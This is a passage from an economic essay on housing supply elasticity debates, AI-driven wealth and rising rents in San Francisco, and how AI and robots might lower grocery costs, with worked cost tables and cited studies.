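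Louie and colleagues replied by testing income per person and population separately, and got the same result with each. They also argue that Wiebe misunderstands the test. Suppose a jobs boom reaches one city with strict housing rules and another with lenient ones. The strict city adds 4 percent more homes and its prices rise 8 percent, while the lenient city adds 9 percent more homes and its prices rise 3 percent. Wiebe is right that the lenient city's population grows more. But for each 1 percent rise in prices, the strict city adds 0.5 percent more homes and the lenient city adds 3 percent, so comparing growth in prices with growth in homes still shows the difference in supply.

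This reply is convincing but incomplete. The comparison would still mislead if something unrelated had made building easier in the strict, booming cities, by just enough to hide their low elasticity. Louie and colleagues think that very unlikely, because San Francisco's builders would have had to keep improving faster than Austin's for decades. They also used changes in demand predicted by factors that should be unrelated to local building conditions, such as a city's mix of industries, its January temperature and its July humidity. The constrained cities were more responsive in six of eight such tests, the opposite of the standard prediction.

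Furth would also limit the comparison to very large, constrained cities. Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025) reply in *Response to Furth (2025)* that the measures were designed for comparing all cities. They also split their sample by size and found no difference in the results for larger cities. That only partly answers Furth's point, since the larger half of 300 metropolitan areas still includes many modest-sized ones. But there are too few places like New York and Los Angeles to give a clear result on their own.

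A stronger objection from Furth is that, at any given rate of income growth, prices rose faster on average in constrained cities, even though the two groups' prices responded equally to extra income. Louie and colleagues point out that there is no matching gap in the number of homes. For supply to explain the price gap, something would have had to raise annual growth in the housing stock by about 1 percentage point in less constrained cities and lower it by the same amount in constrained ones, when the stock grows only about 1 percent a year. They suspect that constrained cities became more desirable. This is plausible, and research they cite suggests the same, but their own test does not establish it.

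Wiebe also questioned treating all the cities in each half as if they had the same elasticity. *Group-Specific Bias in IV Estimates of Housing Supply Elasticity* (Louie, Mondragon and Wieland, 2025) simulated 300 imaginary cities whose true elasticities averaged 1.5 in one half and 3.6 in the other. The method estimated 1.4 and 3.3, so grouping narrows the difference slightly but would not eliminate it.

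The biggest question is whether the four measures capture real constraints. If they are mostly noise, sorting cities by them would show no difference even if supply limits mattered a great deal. Louie and colleagues accept this possibility, and say it would mean that economists know little about which rules hold back building and so can't be confident that relaxing a given rule would help. That is a fair criticism of their opponents, but the same possibility makes the paper weaker evidence that the rules are harmless.

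A test of how fast prices grow might miss a rule's effect on price levels, even if the rule is well measured. Broxterman, Liu and Yezer (2026), in *Why We Still Don't Know Much About Housing Supply Elasticity*, find that rules which reduce the land available for development do not change a city's supply elasticity if they apply uniformly. If a city banned building on half of every neighbourhood's land, homes there would cost more from then on, but prices might respond to later income growth just as they do elsewhere.

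In *GIGO from the San Francisco Fed*, housing researcher Kevin Erdmann offers a way to reconcile the two sides. He accepts that cities now respond to demand about equally but thinks this is because building has become hard almost everywhere. He argues that zoning already blocked most apartments across the country, and that tighter mortgage lending after 2008 then cut off the cheap single-family homes on the edges of cities that had made up for the missing apartments. Comparing cities can't detect a limit that tightened in all of them. Erdmann's explanation also fits Glaeser and Gyourko's finding that construction rates converged.

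Erdmann says supply did differ between cities before the crash, but Louie and colleagues found no clear difference between 1980 and 2000 either. He could answer that their measures are poor, or that metropolitan averages hide what happens to poorer households. If scarcity adds $100,000 to the value of every lot, a $100,000 home doubles in price while a $1 million home rises 10 percent. Poorer families then pay far more or move away, and their leaving raises the city's average income.

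### Why one elasticity may not be enough

Louie and colleagues have since changed their explanation. The 2026 revision of their paper adds housing quality, which includes a home's size, finish and location, alongside the number of homes. In their August 2026 follow-up, they argue that a city as a whole has no single supply elasticity.

They illustrate this with a city where everyone wins the lottery and nobody can move in or out. Prices rise as households bid for better homes, but the number of homes stays the same because the number of households does. An economist would conclude that builders in this city can't respond to demand at all. If many poor migrants arrive instead and builders put up cheap apartments for them, the number of homes rises while prices hardly change, and the same city appears very easy to build in.

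Louie and colleagues found this pattern in real data when they estimated supply elasticities for American metropolitan areas using three measures of demand growth. Housing looked hard to supply when they used growth in income per person, much easier when they used population growth, and in between when they used growth in total income. An AI boom that mostly raises the pay of people already in well-paid jobs would resemble the lottery, pushing prices up without adding many homes, even in a city with lenient rules.

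Louie and colleagues also criticise the main alternative to elasticities, comparing a home's price with what it costs to build. Soltas and Gruber use versions of this gap, as do Potter and Syverson. In Louie and colleagues' model, land's share of a home's value can rise with demand and change with building methods even where no rules restrict construction. So a large gap in San Jose is consistent with strict rules but does not prove that rules caused it.

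### What a cheaper way of building would do

The paper claims that measured differences in housing rules between metropolitan areas don't explain differences in price and housing growth, and its authors infer that relaxing the rules may do little for affordability. They accept that rules can raise prices in particular neighbourhoods. Some readers have taken the paper to mean that building more homes is pointless, but the authors disagree. They would expect more homes and lower prices if a new technique significantly reduced construction costs.

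AI that made construction cheaper would be just such a technique. Its effect on prices depends on how much of the saving competition for land absorbs:

**fall in price = saving × supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)**

The table applies the formula to the earlier estimate that office software and free robots could save 12 percent of the price of an average new house. It uses the same demand elasticity as before, 0.7.

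| Supply elasticity | Fall in price (%) | Extra homes (%) | Saving left mostly for landowners (% of price) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| 1.0 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 3.0 | 9.7 | 6.8 | 2.3 |

If the standard view is right, cities are spread across these rows, and buyers in the most constrained places would gain very little. If Louie and colleagues are right, most cities sit near the row for an elasticity of 1, and buyers in both San Francisco and Houston would get about 60 percent of the saving. AI in construction would then help buyers in expensive cities more than the standard view implies. The saving would still be a smaller share of the price in San Francisco, because land makes up more of the price there.

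AI may also raise incomes, which could push home prices up. The San Francisco Fed found that house prices in 321 metropolitan areas rose on average one for one with income per person. At that rate, if AI raised average income 10 percent and cheaper construction lowered home prices 7.1 percent, prices would end up about 2 percent higher. Homes would be easier to afford for a household whose pay rose with the average, but slightly harder for one that got no raise.

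### What happens when cities add homes

Unlike the test of 300 cities, studies of new buildings measure how nearby rents change when more homes appear. They show how buyers and tenants respond to extra supply, not how readily builders respond to higher prices. Some, but not all, of these studies find that new buildings slow rent growth nearby, and Louie and colleagues see no conflict between those results and their own.

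Market Urbanism's *Xiaodi Li, Misunderstood* (2023) cites an estimate that the housing stock has to grow 3 percent to lower prices 2 percent, and mentions older estimates closer to a 1 percent drop for each 1 percent of growth. Glaeser and Gyourko's 15 million missing homes would be about 10 percent of the current stock, so by the first estimate, building them would lower prices about 7 percent.

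Other estimates of how prices vary with the number of homes differ widely. Among the 25 large markets that grew fastest before 2000, 10 percent more homes went with about 4 percent lower prices. A demand elasticity of 0.7 implies that prices would fall about 15 percent if the country had 10 percent more homes and nothing else changed. Even that would only bring the typical home from 5 times median income to about 4.25 times, still well above the 3.5 times of the 1990s, so a real shortage may not explain all of the increase.

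Austin is the best-known American example of a building boom followed by falling rents. But Austin was already building quickly before the boom, and Glaeser and Gyourko single it out because its prices rose strongly between 2000 and 2020 despite enormous growth in housing. Building lowered rents there only once it had overtaken demand.

Falling rents in Austin also discourage the construction that helps keep rents down. Lower rents make new projects less profitable, and by 2024 permits in the area were well below their 2021 peak. With fewer new apartments opening, rents can start rising again if people keep moving in. AI could reduce this problem by making construction cheaper, which would keep projects profitable at lower rents.

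Remote work drew many people to Austin during the pandemic, and some of that demand may have faded on its own. Comparing Austin with cities that had a similar surge in newcomers but built much less would give a better estimate of construction's effect.

In 2016, Auckland, New Zealand, allowed denser housing on about three-quarters of its residential land, a much larger change than most American cities have made. Permits, particularly for townhouses, later rose to record levels, but economists disagree about how much of the increase the reform caused.

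Comparing land where the rules changed with land where they did not can count the same homes twice. Suppose developers were building 100 homes a year in each area, and after the reform they build 160 on the rezoned land and 80 elsewhere. The gap between the two areas is now 80 homes a year, but the city is building only 40 more than before, because developers moved 20 homes to the rezoned land. Comparing Auckland with other cities avoids this problem but requires a guess about how much Auckland would have built without the reform, when interest rates were very low.

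If the reform did raise the housing stock, it probably lowered rents noticeably. A 5 percent increase in homes would leave rents about 3 to 4 percent lower than they would otherwise have been, based on the Auckland estimates that Buchholz and colleagues use.

American reforms have usually been much smaller. Louie and colleagues cite a 2023 review of zoning changes by Yonah Freemark, a housing researcher, which found mixed and generally modest effects on prices and construction. A 2023 article in *Urban Studies* found that reforms allowing more density were associated with about 0.8 percent more homes within three to nine years. Four researchers affiliated with the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, criticised the article in 2026, and the *Reply to “A Critique of an Urban Studies Article”* attributes much of the disagreement to differences in research design.

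A 0.8 percent increase in the number of homes would lower rents by only about 0.3 to 1.1 percent on the range of estimates above, which would be very hard to see in rent data. One would also expect small reforms to have small effects. In the imaginary Los Angeles project, abolishing the parking rule allowed only two more apartments because a height limit still applied. These studies are therefore good evidence that changing one rule at a time achieves little, but weaker evidence about the effect of relaxing all of a city's binding limits together.

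### Whether new homes reach poorer tenants

Most new homes are too expensive for low-income households, so new construction can help them only through filtering. Suppose a couple moves from a $2,200 apartment into a new one at $3,000. A family paying $1,700 takes the couple's old apartment, and a single parent who was sharing with relatives takes the family's. The new building has made an apartment available that rented for $1,700. This chain of moves breaks if the couple came from another city or if an investor leaves a unit empty.

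Filtering also depends on how much owners renovate older homes. Buchholz and colleagues' best case relied mostly on aging buildings, but Glaeser and Gyourko report that American homes now depreciate more slowly because owners spend more on renovation. The San Francisco Fed says people who already have enough space may spend extra income on renovating or moving to a better area, which would raise prices without adding homes.

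An AI boom could therefore slow filtering or reverse it. If a software engineer buys a worn house in a cheap neighbourhood and remodels it, one fewer old home is left for a low-income family. New construction would reduce this pressure if it offered the location and quality the engineer wants. New towers in central areas may thus have different effects from new houses on the edge of a city, which an average across all new homes would hide.

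### What would settle the dispute

A stronger test of regulation would compare cities that relaxed most of their limits on building at once with similar cities that did not, tracking the number of homes and the level of rents across each metropolitan area for at least a decade. This would separate the effect of the rules from the effects of weather, wages and geography, which a council vote does not change. Few American cities have relaxed their limits that much at once.

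Cheaper construction could provide another test, because a new building technique would reach many cities at about the same time. On the standard view, a similar percentage saving should lower prices much more in cities where it is easy to build than in cities where it is hard. On Louie and colleagues' view, prices should fall by about the same percentage in both. Researchers would have to account for changes in local incomes over the same years, because AI might raise incomes much more in some cities than in others.

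## What AI wealth has done to housing in San Francisco

San Francisco is the first city with both large AI incomes and a housing stock that barely grows. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. Rents and house prices in the city have risen sharply since 2025, while rents nationwide have hardly moved. AI money is probably the main reason for the latest part of the rise, but nobody has measured how much it contributed.

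### Rents, prices and evictions since 2024

The typical rent for a one-bedroom apartment rose from $2,670 a month in early 2024 to $2,810 in February 2025, still 14 percent below the July 2019 peak (The Real Deal, 2025). Growth then sped up, with asking rents rising 14 percent between March and July 2026, though some of that increase is seasonal because rents usually rise in spring (San Francisco Controller's Office, *Status of the San Francisco Economy*, 2026).

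The median rent for a one-bedroom on the rental site Zumper reached $4,000 a month for the first time by the end of May, according to *San Francisco Rents Spike 22% in a Year* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal. A household that spends 30 percent of its income on rent would need $160,000 a year to afford one, just under the region's median household income of $162,000.

Estimates of the yearly rent increase vary widely. For the year to January 2026, the rental site Apartment List put it at 13 percent, according to The Real Deal's *SF rents up 13% as LA prices fall* (2026), while the property data company CoStar put it at 6.3 percent (CoStar News (2026)). Zumper's estimate was 22 percent for the year to May. In August, Zillow's average rent for the metropolitan area was $4,600, more than $1,000 above the year before, which implies a rise of about 28 percent.

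The firms measure rents differently. Zumper reports the median rent on apartments currently advertised, so its figure moves when the mix of listings changes. Suppose five apartments are listed at $2,500, $3,000, $3,500, $4,000 and $4,500, for a median of $3,500. If tenants rent the two cheapest, the median rises to $4,000, although no landlord has raised a rent. Apartment List avoids most of this problem by comparing the same apartments over time. CoStar mainly follows large, professionally managed buildings, while nearly half of San Francisco's renters live in buildings from before 1940. All three track asking rents, which only people who move pay.

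The city stands out on all of these measures. Apartment List's *National Rent Report* shows that national rents fell 0.5 percent in 2024 and 1.2 percent in 2025. In November 2026, they were 0.5 percent higher than a year earlier, and the national vacancy rate was 6.9 percent. San Francisco's vacancy rate was about 3.7 percent in August, according to figures from the property firm Avison Young quoted in *The AI boom made San Francisco so crowded* (Hong, 2026).

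House prices have risen too, mostly for expensive homes. The median single-family home in the city sold for $2.05 million in September, 17 percent more than a year earlier, according to the brokerage Compass. Across the Bay Area, luxury prices rose 13.6 percent between ChatGPT's launch in 2022 and mid-2026, while prices in more affordable neighbourhoods fell 3.8 percent, according to Redfin figures in AFP's *AI gold rush upends San Francisco housing market* (2026). Even luxury prices rose only slightly more than general inflation over those years, so the regional boom is narrower and more recent than stories about bidding wars suggest.

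Eviction notices have also risen. By October the city's Rent Board had counted 44 percent more than in the previous year, according to Main Street Independent's *San Francisco eviction notices rise 44% as AI boom reshapes rents* (2026). Court hearings on evictions had already reached a ten-year high in 2025. An eviction lawyer quoted by AFP blames both the AI boom and the end of pandemic tenant protections.

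### Share wealth and the value of the city's homes

AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which most employees could not sell until recently. By the end of 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees had sold nearly $7 billion of shares, an average of about $11 million each before tax. Real estate agents told AFP that they noticed more activity around the time employees were allowed to start selling.

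Redfin's *OpenAI, Anthropic Employees Could Buy Nearly One-Third of All Homes* (2026) estimates that the two companies' employees could use their shares to buy 29 percent of the homes in the San Francisco metropolitan area. The property brokerage's July estimate assumes that each company would be worth around $1 trillion when it listed on the stock market, and that employees hold about 26 percent of OpenAI and 10 to 15 percent of Anthropic. After tax, those holdings would be worth $135 billion and $63 billion, or $198 billion in all. The area's homes were worth a total of $692 billion in 2024.

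The stake held by Anthropic's staff is now worth more. The company listed on 19 November at $83 a share, valuing it at $1.5 trillion, and its shares closed 17 percent higher that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By Redfin's method, the staff's stake would be worth about $98 billion after tax at the listing price, and the two companies' staff together could buy about a third of the metropolitan area's homes.

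Redfin calls the exercise purely hypothetical. Employees won't put all their money into local houses, because many already own homes and others live elsewhere or will keep their shares. But house prices depend on the few homes for sale each year, so a small part of this wealth could raise them substantially. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic let staff sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day. On the estimate above, that is nearly $10 billion after tax, enough to buy about 4,800 homes at the city's median single-family price. Only a few thousand homes sell in the city each year.

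The listing came too late to explain the summer's price increases, although buyers and sellers may have acted because they expected it. Since OpenAI and Anthropic began preparing to go public, a few sellers have offered to take shares in either company as payment.

### Other explanations

Recovery from the pandemic slump explains part of the rise in rents, and perhaps a larger part than headlines suggest. Consumer prices have risen 31 percent since 2019, so the 2019 peak rent of $3,270 for a one-bedroom equals about $4,280 in today's dollars. Applying Apartment List's increases to the February 2025 rent of $2,810 gives about $3,600 for July 2026. By this rough calculation, rents were still below their 2019 peak after inflation.

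But rents don't have to return to an old peak, and the city has lost some of what produced that one. Ted Egan, San Francisco's chief economist, doubted in early 2025 that AI was behind the recovery in rents. By August 2026 he had concluded that AI's main effect on the city so far was in housing. Egan (2026), in *AI’s Role in San Francisco’s Economic Recovery*, compares three technology booms:

| | 1997–2000 | 2011–13 | 2023–25 |
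|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area venture capital (billions of 2025 dollars) | About 130 | About 65 | 405.5 |
| Change in San Francisco tech jobs | +17,175 | +19,800 | −17,900 |
| Change in all San Francisco jobs | +42,300 | +87,100 | −46,900 |

The earlier booms raised rents largely by bringing in workers. In the latest one, investment was several times larger, but the number of jobs fell because older tech companies were shrinking and AI companies employ few people for the money they raise. Egan told Bloomberg it was a mystery that the city could have "such a hot housing market when you have such a cold labor market". His explanation was that some people are moving in, nobody is moving out and there are no new homes. A small number of very well-paid arrivals can then set the price, much as in Louie and colleagues' imaginary lottery city.

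Hiring has picked up since, but the controller's office finds that most of the past year's job growth came from health care and tourism. Return to the office is also a weak explanation, because office attendance is recovering slowly and remains low compared with other large cities, and over 30 percent of office space is empty.

When a city builds little housing, rising demand increases rents more. But the lack of building can't explain why San Francisco's rents began rising sharply when they did, because the city was also building little when rents were falling. New construction is at its lowest point since the Great Recession, according to a controller's report quoted in CRE Daily's *San Francisco Rents Surge as AI Boom Triggers Bidding Wars*. The San Francisco Budget and Legislative Analyst (2026) attributes the lack of building to construction costs, interest rates and the slow recovery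 of rents. Higher rents should remove the last of these obstacles, but housing permits had shown no sustained rise by June, and the city's permit process is slow.

### How to isolate the effect of AI

The closest thing to a test of AI wealth's effect on housing is a comparison of down payments by the listings site Realtor.com. In San Francisco, San Mateo and Santa Clara counties, where AI companies are concentrated, the median buyer now puts down 25 percent, up from 20 or 21 percent in 2020–2022. In nearby counties with fewer AI employers, the figure stayed at 20 percent, according to a Yahoo Finance story in La Vie Zine's *AI wealth is already changing San Francisco's housing market* (2026). On the region's median home, the extra five points come to more than $60,000.

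Higher mortgage rates could also have led buyers to borrow less. But Mountain View Voice (2026) reports that luxury buyers in Miami, Austin and New York mostly went back to smaller down payments once rates eased, while those in the Bay Area did not. This supports a local wealth effect, but it doesn't show that the wealth came from the new AI companies. Google, Meta and Nvidia are in the same three counties, and their shares have also made many employees rich. The rise in down payments also began slightly before AI came into wide use.

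A better design would use the dates when employees can sell their shares. Companies usually set these in advance, so they don't depend on that month's mortgage rates or the state of the city's recovery. Researchers could check whether prices rise after each date in neighbourhoods where AI staff tend to buy, compared with similar neighbourhoods elsewhere in the Bay Area. Some buyers would borrow against expected wealth and buy before the date, which would make the effect harder to detect. Matching property deeds to employees' names would be more direct, because it would show who bought which homes and when.

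No one seems to have published a study of either kind. The Close's *AI Wealth is Driving San Francisco Home Prices Higher* notes that no transaction-level data connect the OpenAI share sales to home purchases.

### Who gains and who pays

People who sell a home and leave the city gain the most. One seller in the Marina district paid $3.4 million for a house and sold it two years later for $4.9 million, after the agent held an impromptu auction among five cash buyers. Landlords gain whenever a new tenant moves into an apartment.

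Nearly two-thirds of the city's residents rent, and more than a third of households were already spending a large share of their income on rent before this summer. Rent control protects tenants only while they stay in their apartments, which makes it hard to move. A teacher who has a child or finds work across the bay would have to pay market rent for a new place. When tenants stay put, their cheaper apartments stay off the market, and new arrivals have to compete for the rest.

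The buyers who lose out are often well paid. According to a KGO story in La Vie Zine's *AI-fueled housing surge prices out buyers in San Francisco* (2026), a nurse and a construction manager looked at more than 100 homes over eight months, raised their budget from $1.2 million to $1.5 million and made at least a dozen offers. One 800-square-foot house with asbestos in its walls sold for about $400,000 over asking. The couple paused their search with their first baby due in less than two months. Hong describes a Meta engineer who earns nearly $200,000 and shares an apartment outside the city.

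San Francisco's housing costs also affect other states. People who left the Bay Area for another state moved to places where rents were 38 percent lower, according to the California Policy Lab's *Priced Out of the Bay* (2026). The lower rents benefit them, but their arrival raises housing demand where they settle. In Michigan Public's *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'*, Compass's chief economist, Mike Simonsen, makes the same argument about buyers who move to Texas.

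San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, declared a rent emergency in September, and the city has since introduced new tenant protections, which may keep some people in their homes but do not add housing.

### What expensive cities cost everyone else

People who never move to San Francisco may also lose from its housing shortage. Suppose a programmer earns $80,000 in Cleveland and would earn $110,000 in San Francisco because companies there get more out of the same work. If housing costs $35,000 a year more in San Francisco, she stays in Cleveland, and the country produces $30,000 a year less than it could. If more homes brought the extra cost down to $10,000, she would move and be $20,000 a year better off.

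In a 2019 paper, *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh of Chicago and Enrico Moretti of Berkeley tried to estimate these losses. They modeled 220 metropolitan areas to see what would have happened if New York, San Francisco and San Jose had been as easy to build in as the median city. They concluded that housing limits lowered US economic growth by 36 percent between 1964 and 2009. The economist Bryan Caplan calculated that output in 2009 would have been about 14 percent higher without those limits. Advocates of building more housing have cited the paper widely.

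Brian Greaney, an economist at the University of Washington, argues that the result comes from a flaw in the calculation. Models of this kind calculate a city's house price by raising its population to a power, and a lower power means that building is easier. In a city of 4 million people, cutting the power from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the price from 2 to 1.41, or 29 percent, if population is measured in millions. If it is measured in individual people, the price falls from 2,000 to about 45, or 98 percent. The choice of units should not affect the result. Greaney's corrected estimate of the gain is about 0.02 percent of GDP, compared with 14 percent.

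That figure looks too low as an estimate of the real cost. If 5 percent of Americans moved to places where they earned 5 percent more, output would rise 0.25 percent, and neither number is outlandish. But movers might not get the full pay gap between cities, because some of it reflects who lives there. The model also relies on Saiz's elasticities, which Louie and colleagues dispute. The gain from building more in expensive cities is therefore probably well above 0.02 percent and well below 14 percent, and the case for it rests mostly on the benefits to tenants.

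### Whether AI jobs will stay this concentrated

The cost to the rest of the country depends partly on how many AI jobs stay in one place. San Francisco companies received 60 percent of US venture capital for AI between 2023 and 2025, and Egan thinks AI is more concentrated in the city than technology was in the 2010s. The city has over 40 percent of the country's open AI positions, according to one job tracker.

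AI researchers and founders have good reasons to stay close to one another, and investors and experienced staff are already in San Francisco. OpenAI and Anthropic have each leased about a million square feet of offices in the city over the past two years. But older San Francisco tech companies have been moving their payroll elsewhere since before the pandemic. Most people who use AI at work will do so in hospitals, banks and offices around the country, so jobs applying AI should spread much more widely than jobs building it.

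Concentration at the leading companies need not reduce national output much, because they employ so few people. If a housing shortage kept 100,000 workers out of San Francisco, and each would have produced $30,000 more a year there, the country would lose $3 billion of output a year, or about 0.01 percent of GDP. But a few thousand wealthy buyers are enough to raise home prices in the city. Even if the jobs spread to other places, current shareholders may stay and buy homes there.

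## Groceries

Grocery bills should be easier for AI to lower than rent. Most of a grocery bill pays for processing, moving and selling food, and land accounts for very little of the price of a loaf of bread, whereas it accounts for much of the price of a home in San Francisco. The possible gain is also smaller, because Americans spent only 4.8 percent of their disposable income on groceries in 2025, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Food Prices and Spending* (2026). That was down from 6.1 percent in 1997, continuing the long fall in food's share of household budgets.

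### What a $100 basket pays for

Baker and Zachary (2026), in *A More Detailed Food Dollar*, trace each dollar Americans spend on food to the industries that receive it. The table applies their 2023 figures for groceries to a $100 basket. Each row shows only what that industry adds, so the electricity a supermarket buys counts as energy, not retail. The figures exclude finished imports, which make up roughly 15 percent of grocery spending.

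| Part of the basket | Cost | Of which pay and benefits | What AI could affect soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | $28.50 | $15.60 | Ordering, waste, staff schedules, some checkout work |
| Processing | $26.60 | $13.30 | Planning and inspection |
| Wholesale | $11.70 | $6.10 | Demand forecasts and paperwork |
| Crops, livestock, fishing | $10.60 | $2.20 | Little |
| Finance, law, accounting, advertising | $7.20 | $3.50 | Much of the office work |
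| Transport and storage | $6.50 | $3.60 | Routes now, driving later |
| Seed, fertiliser and other farm supplies | $4.80 | $1.80 | Herbicide use |
| Energy | $3.70 | $0.90 | Little, and AI may raise it |

Farmers receive $18.70 of the $100 for their crops and animals. The table shows $10.60 because about $8 of the $18.70 goes to suppliers of seed, fertiliser, fuel and other inputs. The farm share also varies by product. Baker and Zachary put it at 28.4 cents of each dollar spent on fresh vegetables, but 15.6 cents for canned, frozen and dried fruit and vegetables, which need more processing.

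Pay accounts for $47.10 of the basket. Most of it goes to people who stock shelves, cut meat, load pallets and drive trucks, so software alone can affect only a small part of it.

### A saving from software, and one from robots

Suppose that over the next five years AI does four things to the basket. These are assumptions, chosen to be fairly generous:

- **Office work:** It cuts the $3.50 of pay in finance, law, accounting and advertising by 30 percent, which saves $1.05.
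- **Stores, plants, warehouses and trucks:** Better schedules, routes and checkouts save 5 percent of $38.60 in pay, or $1.93.
- **Waste:** Stores throw away 5 percent of their stock, and better forecasts cut that by 15 percent. On about $70 of stock, this saves roughly $0.53.
- **Herbicide:** Weedkiller makes up a fifth of farm supplies, and half of farmland switches to sprayers that use half as much. This saves $0.24.

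The savings total about $3.75. If three-quarters of that reaches shoppers, the basket costs $2.80 less, which would save the average household about $180 a year on its $6,491 of grocery spending.

Robots could save more. If they did a third of the physical work on farms and in plants, warehouses, trucks and stores, at half the cost of the workers they replaced, the total saving would be about $8.60. If the robots were free, it would be about $15.40. Even then, most of the basket's price would remain, because the robots would do only a third of the physical work and would not replace land, buildings, energy or ingredients.

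Cheaper food would help poor households most relative to their income. The lowest-income fifth spent 33 percent of their pre-tax income on food in 2024, including restaurant meals, compared with 6.4 percent for the highest-income fifth. A 3 percent fall in food prices would therefore save the poorest group about 1 percent of its income and the richest group 0.2 percent.

### Why groceries became more expensive

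Grocery prices have risen 33 percent since the beginning of 2019, after rising only 6.4 percent in the seven and a half years before that, according to LexObserver (2026). USDA's *Food Price Outlook* (2026) shows that prices increased 11.4 percent in 2022 and 5.0 percent in 2023, more than half of the total rise, and have since grown more slowly than their long-run average of 2.6 percent a year.

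Pay has roughly kept up with grocery prices since late 2021, but in the late 2010s it rose much faster, making groceries easier to afford. Between December 2015 and December 2019, weekly earnings of rank-and-file workers rose 11.6 percent and grocery prices rose 0.4 percent. Between December 2021 and December 2025, earnings rose 16.9 percent and grocery prices rose 17.9 percent, according to the Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank.

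The causes differ from one food to the next:

- **Eggs:** Bird flu killed laying hens, and shop prices rose 32.2 percent in 2022 and 21.9 percent in 2025. Farmers have since rebuilt their flocks, and USDA expects prices to fall 29.4 percent in 2026.
- **Beef:** Ground beef reached $6.82 a pound in June 2026, 79 percent more than at the start of 2019, according to Durbin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet the Americans learning to go without after the biggest grocery inflation*. Ranchers have fewer cattle after years of shrinking their herds. Rebuilding makes the shortage worse at first, because a cow kept for breeding doesn't go to slaughter.
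- **Coffee:** Prices are up 54 percent since 2019. Drought in Vietnam, heavy rain in Indonesia and hot, dry weather in Brazil cut harvests, and the US taxed coffee imports for most of 2025.
- **Tomatoes:** Fresh tomatoes cost 19.5 percent more in June 2026 than a year earlier, which Durbin (2026), in *‘Rockets and feathers’*, attributes to a 17 percent tariff on Mexican tomatoes.

Energy costs contributed to the 2022 surge, but they explain little of what has happened in 2026. In July, energy prices were 14.7 percent higher than a year earlier because of the Iran conflict, while groceries were up 2.7 percent. *The July 2026 CPI and PPI Reports* (Dalheimer and Foster, 2026) notes that dairy, which uses a lot of energy and transport, got slightly cheaper. If energy had been driving food prices, energy-intensive foods should have gone up most. October's 0.4 percent monthly increase had separate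 causes for different foods, "from turkey to lettuce to coffee", according to Purdue University's *Food Prices*.

Energy accounts for $3.70 of the basket, so a 14.7 percent rise in energy costs adds 54 cents. Cowen worries that AI's demand for power could make food more expensive in the short run, but energy's small share of the basket limits this effect. If data centres raised every energy cost in the food industry by 10 percent, the basket would cost 37 cents more, which would cancel about a tenth of the software saving.

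Disease, weather and tariffs can easily raise grocery prices by more than AI might lower them. A household that buys a pound of ground beef a week pays about $157 a year more than it would at early-2019 prices, enough to offset most of the $180 that software might save it on all groceries after five years.

### What AI has done on farms and in stores

The best-known AI tool in American farming is probably the camera-guided sprayer, which recognises weeds and sprays only those instead of the whole field. John Deere, the main seller, says its customers used 59 percent less herbicide on average in 2024. That figure is the company's own, and savings depend on how weedy the field is. Even if every farm did as well, shoppers would hardly notice, because herbicide is such a small part of the final price. If herbicide accounts for about $1 of the basket, as assumed above, the saving would be under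 60 cents.

Yield prediction estimates the size of a harvest from satellite images, weather and soil data. Forecasts help processors and grocers book the right amount of storage and transport, but they don't increase the harvest. Larger savings would have to come from better crops, which Cowen expects AI to produce eventually. A seed that yields 20 percent more spreads the cost of land, fuel and machinery over more food, so it saves on parts of the farm budget that a sprayer doesn't affect.

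Results in stores are somewhat better documented. The Pacific Coast Food Waste Commitment, a partnership of West Coast governments and food companies, tested AI ordering systems at two grocery retailers and reported 14.8 percent less food waste per store. Robert Sanders, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, used data from a grocery chain to simulate prices that fall automatically as food nears its expiry date. In the simulation, waste fell 21 percent and the chain's gross margin rose 3 percent. The grocer kept part of the benefit, though shoppers would pay less for food close to its expiry date.

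Stores have had less success automating checkout. Amazon's large supermarkets had a cashierless system that used cameras and sensors to work out what customers took, but Amazon replaced it in 2024 with carts that scan items. Self-checkout machines, an older technology, mostly move the work of scanning from the cashier to the customer.

Driverless trucks began commercial runs in Texas in 2025 and could lower the cost of long routes between warehouses. But all the pay in food transport and storage accounts for $3.60 of the basket, and much of that goes to local drivers and warehouse staff, whom driverless highway trucks would not replace.

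None of these trials measured whether savings lowered shelf prices. They show that AI can reduce certain costs, and shoppers could gain at most the share of their grocery bill that those costs make up.

### Thin margins in stores, thicker ones in processing

American supermarkets typically keep less than 2 cents of each dollar of sales as profit after tax. Shoppers can compare prices easily and often have several stores nearby, so supermarkets have to compete hard on price. In the second quarter of 2026, Costco, Walmart and Aldi took market share from traditional grocers, Durbin reports, and Walmart lowered prices on ground beef, corn and other foods in July. Competition like this should lead supermarkets to pass most of any saving in their stores on to shoppers.

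A grocer with a thin margin won't necessarily pass most of a cost saving on to shoppers. The only supermarket in a small town may earn little because it sells too little to cover its fixed costs comfortably, yet it could keep much of a saving without losing customers.

Food processing is more concentrated than grocery retail. Four companies slaughter about 85 percent of the country's grain-fed cattle. Two of them, Tyson and Cargill, agreed in 2025 to pay $87.5 million to settle shoppers' claims that they had fixed beef prices. Neither admitted wrongdoing. If AI saved these companies money, they would have less reason to cut prices than a supermarket competing with a nearby Aldi. Makers of famous brands also face less pressure to cut prices. PepsiCo raised prices by double-digit percentages for eight quarters in a row in 2022 and 2023, and began cutting some snack prices only after demand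 weakened. Competition from store brands, whose sales reached a record $282.8 billion last year, limits how much these companies can charge.

Prices also tend to fall more slowly than they rise. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, told Durbin that this happens because stores don't like to cut prices on stock they bought when it was expensive, and companies want to keep their higher revenue. He also said that shoppers hunt for bargains when prices jump and stop when prices ease, so stores have less to gain from cutting further.

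Egg prices suggest that lower farm prices can take years to reach shoppers. Based on USDA's yearly price changes and its 2026 forecast, farm-level egg prices in 2026 will be about 26 percent lower than in 2021, while store prices will be about 25 percent higher, similar to the 24 percent rise in grocery prices overall. Some of the gap reflects higher costs for packaging, transport and store staff, and farm-level prices also swing much more than the prices in supermarkets' long-term contracts.

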